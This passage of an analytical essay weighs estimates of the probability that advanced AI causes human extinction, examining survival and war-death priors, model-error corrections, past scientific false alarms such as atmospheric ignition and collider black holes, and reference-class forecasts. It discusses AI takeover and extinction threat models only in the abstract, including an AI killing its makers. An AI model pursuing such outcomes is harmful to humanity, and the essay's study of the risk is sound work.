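Only the mammal rate is based on data. When asked to break down his number, Grilo gave a 0.1 percent chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30 percent in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01 percent chance of extinction if it did. Their product is 10^−7, but he chose them to be consistent with that total, so they add no support to it. He asks the other side for a detailed model but has not supplied one himself. Tight control today, his reason for the discount, might justify a low figure for the next few years, but the century figure of 0.001 percent assumes that the control lasts.

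The other party to the bet thought mammal lifespans were barely relevant, because there was no significant technology for 99.99 percent of the last million years, and that a better comparison was what *Homo sapiens* did to the less intelligent hominids. Grilo answered that he could not tell whether extinction risk had risen in the past hundred years, and cited his estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war, about six in a trillion. Elsewhere he put the same risk at about six in ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 93, but both are far below the mammal rate.

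The comparison with hominids is more damaging than this answer suggests, partly because Grilo accepts a similar one. In another thread he wrote that the best reference class for AI is how species have gone extinct, citing an analysis by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt found that most species die out because of another species they had no chance to adapt to, a natural disaster, or the damage that either does to their habitat. Grilo agreed that advanced AI is much more like a new species than like a car.

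A mammal species that met an overwhelming rival once every million years on average, and always died out when it did, would have an extinction rate of one in a million a year, the same as Grilo's prior. Yet its risk once the rival appeared would be 100 percent. An average lifespan combines long quiet periods with rare deadly ones, so a forecaster can't work out the risk in each from the average alone. To apply it to AI, a forecaster has to say how likely people are to build such a rival and how likely they are to survive it, neither of which can be estimated from the mammal fossil record.

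### Extrapolating from past wars

Grilo's more elaborate argument uses the record of deaths in war. An AI would need some means of killing everyone, and the obvious ones are weapons and disease. If history makes it extremely improbable that a war kills everyone, then most of that improbability also applies to a war fought by an AI. Grilo claims that past wars and terrorist attacks are strong evidence that neither an AI war nor an AI terrorist attack would cause extinction. He also thinks we would need extraordinary evidence to believe that an AI, biological or nuclear war had a decent chance of killing everyone.

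Grilo was responding to Stephen Clare, a researcher who had estimated a chance of about 1 percent that a war would cause extinction over 77 years, or 0.0124 percent a year. Clare had relied on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by the same factor, no matter how many people have already died. Grilo pointed out that this gives a war that has killed 800 million people the same chance of reaching 8 billion as a war that has killed 8 billion has of reaching 80 billion. Since there aren't 80 billion people, the real probability must at some point fall faster than the power law predicts.

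Grilo took a dataset of combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 and expressed each year's deaths as a share of the world population. He kept the worst tenth of the years, fitted 111 types of probability distribution to them, and used each to estimate the chance of a year in which war kills everyone. Assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths, the 100 best fits gave a median probability of 6.36 × 10^−14 a year, or about one in 16 trillion. In the worst year on record, combatant deaths came to 0.15 percent of the world population.

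Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, told Grilo that the calculations were "fun, but they are not science". There are so few very large wars that the shape of the distribution's tail is mostly noise, and the measure of fit that Grilo used is a poor guide for this kind of data. Clauset would first test which distributions are statistically plausible, then combine those. Grilo replied that noisy data is a reason to rely more on prior knowledge, such as the fact that deaths can't exceed the population. But he conceded that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

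Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested running the same method on deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years, which would give an absurdly low probability that an asteroid ever kills a billion people. Greenblatt argued that either the method produces bad priors or people routinely and rightly abandon such priors when they have other evidence, in this case about asteroid collisions. Grilo answered that extrapolating from wars is much safer because wars have come within a factor of a few hundred of killing everyone, while asteroids have not come within a factor of ten million. He added that physical models also put the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets near 2 × 10^−14 a year. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, and Grilo's reply does not rebut his argument on that question.

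Greenblatt also objected to the median. On Grilo's central assumption, the 111 fits gave yearly extinction probabilities from zero to 2.95 percent. If only one fit can be right and nobody knows which, the probability of extinction is the weighted average of their estimates, and a few high estimates dominate an average. Grilo accepted this in theory but thought that an average discards the information in the low estimates. In his example, 33 fits have an average of about 10^−13, and adding one with a probability of 0.0219 percent raises the average to 6.45 × 10^−6, more than 50 million times higher. He thought the extra fit should get almost no weight.

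Giving the extra fit almost no weight would have to mean about one part in two billion, since only then would it contribute no more than the other 33 together. Some twenty noisy data points can't justify that much confidence. Equal weights look just as bad, because the highest fit alone would then add a 2.6 percent risk of extinction by war per century, which is more than Clare ever claimed. The war record seems compatible with almost any estimate below Clare's, because the estimate depends on weights that can't be derived from the record.

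Clare did lower his estimate, persuaded by an argument about an intermediate step in the calculation. For the yearly risk to be as high as he had said, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year would need about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Clare found this high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and allowed that his figure might be ten times too large. He still rejected the estimate of one in 16 trillion. He argued that the Second World War was bigger than earlier wars because of new weapons and global reach, so the odds of a huge war had changed by then and have probably changed again since. Grilo replied that deaths in conflict, as a share of population, show no clear trend since 1400, and that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has shrunk by 89 percent since 1962.

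The war data gives little support to Grilo's figure on AI. He wrote that a yearly probability like 6 × 10^−14 would make no sense for AI, and his own figure is more than a million times higher. He also thinks the greatest danger from AI is that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, which records of war deaths do not capture. At most, the war data lowers the probability of extinction through war.

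### The chance that the model is wrong

A probability as small as Grilo's depends on great confidence in the reasoning behind it, since an error in the reasoning could easily matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose someone accepts his 0.001 percent per century but gives 1 percent credence to the possibility that his approach is wrong for AI, and in that case puts the risk at 1 percent per century. The total is

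*0.99 × 0.001% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.011%*

The possibility of error adds 0.01 percent, ten times the figure that the model produced. The next table repeats the sum for other values.

| Credence that the model is wrong | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if the risk is then 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.0% |

Even on the milder assumption, Grilo must be 99.9 percent sure of his approach to keep the total probability within about twice his own estimate. That is a lot of confidence to place in an approach based on the average lifespan of a mammal species and a guess about control.

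A dispute about human height shows how a model that fits well can fail. Grilo had compared his low estimates for war with the chance that someone born in 2024 grows as tall as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Another forum writer, Linch, replied that people rule this out because bones would break, food and air would run out, and no one grows fast enough, not because they have looked at a distribution of heights. A bell curve for men with an average of 172 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm would give a chance of about one in a billion billion of reaching 242 cm, yet the 33rd tallest person on record was that tall. Grilo, who looked up the ranking, said he would have avoided the error by fitting only the tallest people. That probably would have worked for height, because the tallest people can be measured, but there are no past human extinctions to fit.

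Grilo responds to arguments from model error with the serious objection that assigning credences of 1 percent can also do great damage. He observes that people tend to give probabilities between 1 and 99 percent to events they do not understand, when the truth may be smaller by many orders of magnitude. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20 or 200. If 60 percent choose the right answer, 2, and the rest split evenly, the average is about 45. Even if each wrong answer gets only 3.3 percent of the weight, the average is still about 9.

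The example works because physicists have overwhelming evidence for a power of 2, which justifies giving the other answers practically no weight. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI carries a risk of one in ten million a year, so a 1 percent credence in some other model seems modest. Still, the resulting total is only 0.011 percent, about a ninth of the survival prior, and reaching a 10 percent forecast from there would take a Bayes factor of about 1,000. Model error yields 5 percent only under assumptions like those in the bottom right corner of the table, where the low model has an even chance of being wrong and the risk is 10 percent if it is. A forecaster would need reasons specific to AI to justify those assumptions.

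### Thorstad's two-part challenge

The same correction, adding 0.01 percent for model error, would hardly change Thorstad's estimate. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert reminded him that he had once put existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, though he was reluctant to give any number. They took this to mean about 1 in 600, or 0.17 percent. Moving from the 0.1 percent prior to that figure implies a Bayes factor of 1.7, so Thorstad treats everything written about AI, engineered pandemics and other risks as weaker evidence than one modest clinical trial, which MacAskill had put at a factor of 3.

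Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, divides his case into two parts, Antecedent Implausibility and Insufficient Evidence. The first is that claims of a large near-term existential risk from AI or biotechnology are implausible before anyone looks at the arguments, so they deserve a low prior. The second is that the arguments offered so far are too weak to justify moving far from that prior. In terms of Bayes' rule, he thinks the prior odds are small and the Bayes factor is close to 1. Defenders of these claims could challenge either part, and Thorstad would like them to do so with long, rigorous arguments.

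He defends the low prior with base rates. Many species last for millions of years, and humans are numerous, widely spread and able to respond to a threat. When Pierson and Gibert asked why 1 in 6 was less plausible than 1 in 600, he used pandemics as an example. He knows of only one mammal species that has died out from a pandemic, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans can make vaccines, and some people are on submarines.

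His other argument is that each hazard researchers rule out should lower the total probability of extinction, unless there is independent evidence that the total is high. Researchers have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found that none is likely to kill everyone. Those who still expect a high total have therefore moved most of it onto hazards that nobody can study well, such as future AI. Thorstad calls this "regression to the inscrutable". The move would be correct if there were independent evidence for a high total, just as someone who knows that one sentence in fifty is false, and has verified 49, should suspect the last.

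This is right about the total, but he goes further and says that the estimates for the remaining hazards should fall "pretty heavily, too". Learning that asteroids are harmless is evidence about AI only if the same people, reasoning in the same way, had confidently predicted death by asteroid. Ord's estimates don't fit that description, since he puts the combined risk from all natural hazards at 1 in 10,000. The inference is stronger when earlier warnings from the same source have failed.

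Thorstad's earlier *Epistemics* post, on extraordinary claims, describes two cases in which people he associates with effective altruism were too easily persuaded. In one, the economist Robin Hanson gives substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings are of real devices of astonishing power. Of the more than 100,000 sightings reported since 1940, Hanson counts at least a thousand as both dramatic and hard to explain. Thorstad complains that Hanson gives no argument for dismissing the standard explanation, which is that the witnesses were mistaken. He also asks why the same reasoning would not support ghosts and Bigfoot.

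The other case concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed that Japan's central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars by keeping money too tight. As confirmation, he cited growth of 2.3 percent after the bank changed course in 2013, and said the economy had been shrinking before then. Matthew Barnett, whom Thorstad quotes, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, except during the global recession, and that the trend did not visibly change. If the economy would have grown at about that rate anyway, the growth has a Bayes factor close to 1, even though it fits Yudkowsky's claim.

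Both cases are good examples of weak evidence, but neither is about AI or extinction. The post ends with the question of whether claims of high existential risk have better support, but it does not go through the arguments for them. It gives readers some reason to distrust two people's judgement, but no estimate of how strong the case for AI risk is.

### The naming game

In the 2025 post, Thorstad argues against a defense of these claims that he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. The defender concedes that a claim is unproven, asks for it to be given a small probability, such as 1 percent, and argues that this is enough because so much is at stake. Thorstad objects that anyone can defend any claim this way. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, and critics replied that there might equally be a god who punishes believers.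 Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

The sensible reply to this is that the time of carols is wildly improbable, and Thorstad says he would not hesitate to put its probability below 10^−100. Naming a rival scenario about the opposite outcome would be a silly reply. One has to compare how plausible the scenarios are, which takes evidence, and naming a scenario provides none.

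Thorstad adds that very low probabilities are normal for strong, detailed claims about the future. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1, so no more than a hundred such claims can each have a probability of 1 percent, and people can invent far more than a hundred. His main target is the form of the time of perils view that makes the future enormously valuable. In this form, risk is 10 or 20 percent this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. He doubts that this combination of claims deserves a probability anywhere near 1 percent, and says it is not obvious that even 10^−15 is right.

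The argument has much less force against a forecast of extinction this century, which requires only the first item in the package. Extinction could also happen in a huge number of different ways, and their probabilities add up. David Mathers made a similar point in the comments: many quite different paths lead to a time of perils, whereas a time of carols requires one bizarre arrangement. He added that people generally want to avoid dying and will try to reduce the risk, while hardly anybody wants a time of carols.

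Each uncertain step added to a story about AI makes that story less probable. If a story has six such steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before, its probability is 26 percent. If each step has a 30 percent chance instead, the probability is less than 0.1 percent. A critic can fairly make this point, but must then estimate the probability of each step and add the probabilities of the other stories that end the same way.

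### What to believe and what to do

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the two writers whom Thorstad accuses of the gambit, says he was making a point about decisions. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that a model can be 99 percent likely to be right and still be a poor guide to what is at stake. Suppose a safety project is worth 1 unit of good under that model and a million under a rival model with a credence of 1 percent. The project's expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of it from the model that is probably wrong. A critic who wants to show that the stakes are low must therefore show that the rival model has a negligible probability, which is a much stronger claim than that the model is probably false.

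Chappell found the mistake in an academic paper where Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell allows one exception to his own argument, where another scenario with equally high stakes points the opposite way. In a comment under *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he explained that a 1 percent chance of enormous stakes matters a great deal by itself, but other possibilities could still outweigh it.

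This is a sound point about decisions, but it doesn't change the probability. The rival model has a credence of 1 percent both before and after the multiplication. Someone can hold that extinction by AI has a probability of 0.1 percent and also that governments should spend heavily to prevent it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Someone can also think the risk is high and oppose heavy spending. Thorstad compares longtermist charities to a rich foundation that locked its granary in 1930 to save the grain for future people, with no clear idea how to help them. That argument is about how to use money, and it could be right even if the risk were 10 percent.

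Thorstad's low figure covers only existential risk, and he also worries about other dangers from AI, including autonomous weapons, fraud and surveillance. Chappell's argument gives no reason to raise that figure. The 1 percent in Chappell's post was an illustration, and he protested that Thorstad had misread it as an estimate made up without evidence. Judging by the text of the post, Chappell is right.

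### Who has to persuade whom

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about where the argument over probabilities should start. Thorstad holds that strong and implausible claims have a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who thinks the probability is higher must argue for it at length. Chappell replied that reasonable people differ about which claims are implausible. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, such as great confidence that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years. Chappell says a critic may report that his prior is low, but can't treat it as the default that others have to accept until they refute it, and must also offer an argument if he wants to change their minds.

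Thorstad replied that he calls the arguments inconclusive and lets readers decide how badly they fail, because he writes for academics, who dislike being told what probability to assign. He said almost all of them are more sceptical than he is, and that editors have rejected his papers because they thought the views he criticised were not worth refuting. Mathers questioned how much this proves. He guessed that most philosophers would call the time of perils quite unlikely but admit they had no idea how unlikely, which is far from giving it a negligible probability. He also noted that leading journals publish work on both sides.

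The person who gives the more extreme probability isn't always the less reasonable one. A commenter under Chappell's post compared someone who gives the time of perils a probability of 10 percent with someone who gives it 10^−20. The second person looks absurdly overconfident, but the first seems committed to thinking that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible, which also looks overconfident. The commenter later withdrew this objection after realising that the risk need only fall in proportion to the number of centuries survived. A risk of one in ten thousand in the ten-thousandth century is small, but not a wild claim. It took some mathematics, not just a look at the two probabilities, to discover which one required extreme confidence.

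When Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just means implausible, and that beyond this "we're mostly back to priors". That may be as far as anyone can get with claims about the next billion years. For extinction this century, there is at least a shared record of survival, and we can measure the disagreement. Going from Thorstad's 1 in 600 to Ord's 1 in 6 multiplies the odds by 120. Part of the gap comes from how much weight to put on the hypothesis that this century is exceptional. The mixture prior with 1 percent on that hypothesis came to 0.2 percent, close to Thorstad's figure, while Ord puts about half of his total weight on it. The rest comes from different estimates of the risk in such a century.

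Thorstad came closest to saying how evidence could close the gap when the interviewers raised predictions that would have sounded mad in 1750, such as that people would walk on the moon or wipe out smallpox. They asked whether it was worth searching for the few true claims of that kind among the many false ones. He replied that it depends on how likely a searcher is to recognise a true claim and how likely to mistake a false one for true. He thinks mistakes of the second kind are common but gives no figure. A searcher who recognises nine in ten true claims would have to accept less than 0.75 percent of false ones for their judgment to raise a claim's probability from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6.

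## Earlier warnings that came with a specific mechanism

Neither Thorstad nor MacAskill estimated how often warnings that come with a specific mechanism turn out to be false. Physics provides two examples of such false alarms. Physicists worried that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and critics of particle colliders worried that the machines would create something that would consume the Earth. The scientists involved left a good record of how they rejected both worries.

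### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion made the air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion then heated the air around it, the reaction might spread across the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel by train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated the chance that two nitrogen nuclei would react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*,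 and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Teller wrote up the full argument with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a secret 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. A fire can spread only if burning air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. The air gains energy from fusion. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch. The air loses energy because electrons take heat from the nuclei and radiate it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

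The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, even on the pessimistic assumption. The margin was smaller at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach them. The three still could not exclude some more complicated kind of burning, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Kent (2003) discusses this closing caution in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

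Experiments in the 1950s provided evidence that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. A bomb heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, too little for most nuclei to overcome their electrical repulsion. Bombs also became more than a thousand times as powerful, and even the 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961 did not ignite the air.

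It is unclear how worried the experts had been. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the first test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent gives this number, but Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving a probability. Bethe, who had earlier written that there was no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

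### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how people began to worry that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, and then joined three colleagues in reviewing the possible disasters.

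Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three disaster scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth, which they dismissed because gravity in the collisions would be about 10^22 times weaker than the nuclear force. The second was that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and that a violent collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and be catastrophic. The third was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A dangerous strangelet would pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

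For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would also need a negative charge, since positive ones would repel nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to produce them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the lumps to be negatively charged or the collider to produce them. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had looked for strangelets and found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

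*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that present-day accelerators could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might become strong at the energies of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC's reviewers therefore needed other arguments in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They expected any such black hole to decay almost at once, because whatever particles can combine to make it can also come back out. They also used astronomy to examine what would happen if they were wrong about this.

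### Collisions that nature has already run

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth at energies above the LHC's for 4.5 billion years. Ellis and colleagues count more than 3 × 10^22 such impacts, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The Sun has received the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31.

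This is a survival argument, like the one behind the 0.1 percent prior, but much stronger. By the one-in-ten test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to humanity, the Earth's survival limits the chance that one LHC programme destroys a planet to about 1 in 43,000, and the Sun's survival limits the chance that it destroys a star to about 1 in 430 million. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries only limits the risk of extinction to 1 in 870 per century. More importantly, the cosmic-ray collisions were at least as energetic as the ones people feared, whereas none of the 2,000 centuries included advanced AI.

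The cosmic-ray argument had a gap at first. A cosmic ray hits a planet that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may fly out the other side. The LHC's beams meet head-on, and their products can be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. A stable, uncharged black hole made by the LHC might therefore be deadly even if the same kind made by a cosmic ray was harmless. Physicists closed this gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Any black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

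The RHIC reviewers had cited the Moon as evidence of safety, because about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have happened there without creating a dangerous strangelet. But the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe if strangelets formed only from gold nuclei and only at rest. The reviewers at first presented risk limits based on this kind of evidence as sufficient on their own. After Kent objected that one of these limits allowed a risk as high as 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth, the reviewers withdrew the claim and relied on theory instead.

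The Earth's survival is also biased evidence, for the same reason as humanity's. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, reduced the bias by looking at other planets and at very old stars, which could have been destroyed without killing us. That method doesn't work for vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would reach us as soon as the light that revealed it. For this case they argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's chance of surviving a given period doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation isn't evidence about the rate of most such catastrophes. His objection doesn't affect the evidence from other planets and stars.

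There seems to be no comparable evidence from nature for AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. The nearest natural equivalent would be other civilisations that have built advanced AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of dangers from outside includes a hostile race of space-colonising robots, and the absence of any such arrival is some evidence that they are rare. But an AI could kill its makers without ever leaving their planet, and nobody knows whether any other civilisation has built one, so there may have been no trials at all.

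Existing AI systems have been tried many times, but they are less capable than the systems people fear. The RHIC reviewers were reassured about strangelets because lower-energy accelerators had run without disaster and theory predicted that strangelets would form less readily at higher energies. People who worry about AI expect the danger to grow with capability, so on their view even a clean record from weaker systems would be much weaker evidence of safety.

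### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider debate to work out how much a safety argument can prove. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

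The earlier correction to Grilo's estimate for model error uses this formula. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If the reader's two probabilities stayed the same, the total would still be one in a million.

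An estimate of one chance in a thousand of a flaw is, if anything, too low. A strangelet analysis that supported the case for RHIC had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American bomb designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the bias in its safety case.

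However, none of the known flaws in the ignition and collider arguments hid a real danger. Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), that the physicists who ruled out ignition had overlooked the bomb's neutrons, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, but this didn't affect whether the air would burn. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, may be very small, though a handful of cases can't show how small. For this reason, Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments. The LHC safety case had several against danger from black holes, and a mistake about their decay would not have affected the evidence from dense stars.

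They also note that the formula has the opposite effect on extremely high estimates. Let A now mean that a specific argument for AI catastrophe is sound. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 90 percent if the argument is sound, and the survival prior's 0.1 percent if it is not. Someone who gives the argument a 1 percent chance of being sound should put the total risk at 1 percent. If they give it a 10 percent chance, the total is 9.1 percent, and if they give it a 50 percent chance, the total is 45 percent.

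A small doubt about an argument can greatly raise a very low risk estimate, but it barely lowers a high one. One chance in a thousand of a flaw multiplied the risk in the safety report by a thousand, but it would lower the 90 percent estimate only to 89.9. Lowering a high estimate substantially takes large doubts, which are reasonable when an argument is informal and nobody has tested its steps. Even so, a forecast of 10 percent requires only an 11 percent chance that this argument is sound, so a critic who thinks it is probably wrong has not yet ruled that forecast out.

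### What failed predictions are worth

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and none of those predictions has come true. An optimist can infer that the next one will probably fail too. The usual reply is that religious prophecies and warnings by leading scientists belong in different reference classes.

The reply is right about prophecy. Prophets would presumably announce the end about as often in a safe world as in a doomed one, so a prophecy has a Bayes factor close to 1. A thousand failed prophecies confirm that prophets are unreliable, but they are very weak evidence about people who reach their conclusions in some other way. A track record that combined prophets and physicists would mostly reflect the prophets, because there are so many of them.

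But scientific warnings have failed as well. Besides the atmosphere, physicists considered whether bombs might ignite the oceans. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* recounts a fear that accelerators would make an abnormal form of nuclear matter that could consume the Earth. With black holes, strangelets and the decay of empty space, that makes six alarms and no disasters. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each alarm had carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all six 53 percent of the time. The record therefore favours the view that such alarms are always false over the view that one in ten is true by less than 2 to 1. The alarms are also related, so they count for less than six separate trials.

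A list of failed extinction warnings is one-sided, since nobody would be left to add one that came true. Warnings about smaller disasters avoid this problem, and some of them do come true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch. *Challenger* is a famous case because the engineers were right, so we can't use it to estimate how often such warnings are correct, but it shows that a mechanism and expert judgement can be good evidence without a measured failure rate.

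Experts also responded differently to the physics alarms than to the one about AI. By Bethe's account, Teller quickly gave up the idea of ignition, and the collider reviewers never thought a disaster likely. No large share of physicists studied either argument and still gave extinction a probability of 5 or 10 percent, whereas many AI researchers do. Presumably, fewer false arguments survive expert criticism than are proposed, so the AI argument deserves more weight than Teller's question did in 1942.

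Optimists can reasonably reply that physicists dispelled the fear of igniting the atmosphere by comparing two rates and then measuring the one they were unsure of. Nobody can yet do the same for systems far more capable than humans, so a false argument about them might persist as easily as a true one.

The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless technologies that provoke a warning with a specific mechanism, multiplied by the fraction of those warnings that survive expert criticism. If critics could not test the false warnings, and half of them survived instead of a tenth, the Bayes factor would be five times smaller.

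We can't estimate either fraction from the ignition and collider cases, because they are alarms that people already know about. To estimate how often a harmless technology provokes such an alarm, we also have to count the harmless technologies that provoked none. Freitas-Groff's tally of threatening inventions is one place to start.

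## Freitas-Groff's priors from many reference classes

The survival prior uses past centuries as its reference class, and the record of failed doom predictions uses past warnings. Either could be the wrong class for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) used many classes, from large animals that died out after humans arrived to cars with dangerous defects. He estimated a starting probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI more capable than people at almost everything) causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent.

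Over fifty years, the survival prior is 0.05 percent. Moving from there to Freitas-Groff's lower average takes a Bayes factor of about 0.6, and moving to his higher average takes 78. The ends of his range correspond to factors of 0.2 and 400. A forecaster who relies only on past cases can therefore end up below the survival prior or far above it.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic and invites readers to change his weights. It won one of two second prizes in a contest that the funder Open Philanthropy ran to find challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest received 135 entries and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

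The estimates are also conditional on superhuman AI existing. They cover its first fifty years, so they work as forecasts for 2070 only if it arrives almost immediately. Someone who gives such AI only an even chance of arriving in time should roughly halve them.

### Why start from past cases

People who start from reference classes usually cite *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and base their forecasts on their own plans and scenarios, neglecting the statistics of the past, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. They called this the inside view, and thought the outside view, which relies on the statistics of similar cases, was much more likely to be realistic when both are applied with equal skill.

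The method works well where past cases are plentiful and alike. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, built a database of them that planners have used to correct cost estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. Such records show that planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51 percent, according to *The outside view*. The Good Judgment Project ran a randomised trial of a one-hour forecasting course that included the outside view, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The course also taught probabilistic reasoning and how to avoid biases, so any benefit from it would not show how much the outside view contributed.

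In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalls a colleague's grim forecast for a team Kahneman belonged to, based on a comparison with other teams. The forecast proved very accurate, but Kahneman calls this a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that an outside view gives the right ballpark if the reference class is properly chosen, and people disagree about which reference class is proper for AI.

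### Known threats to human survival

One of Freitas-Groff's classes consists of threats that people have plausibly said could kill everyone and whose risk somebody has estimated with some empirical basis. It includes asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and nanotechnology. He leaves out estimates that rest on personal judgement, such as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. He uses this class because the case for danger from AI is also mostly a compelling argument. He would bet that an educated reader who read about supervolcanoes and superhuman AI in chapters of the same book, and didn't check the evidence further, would find them about equally threatening.

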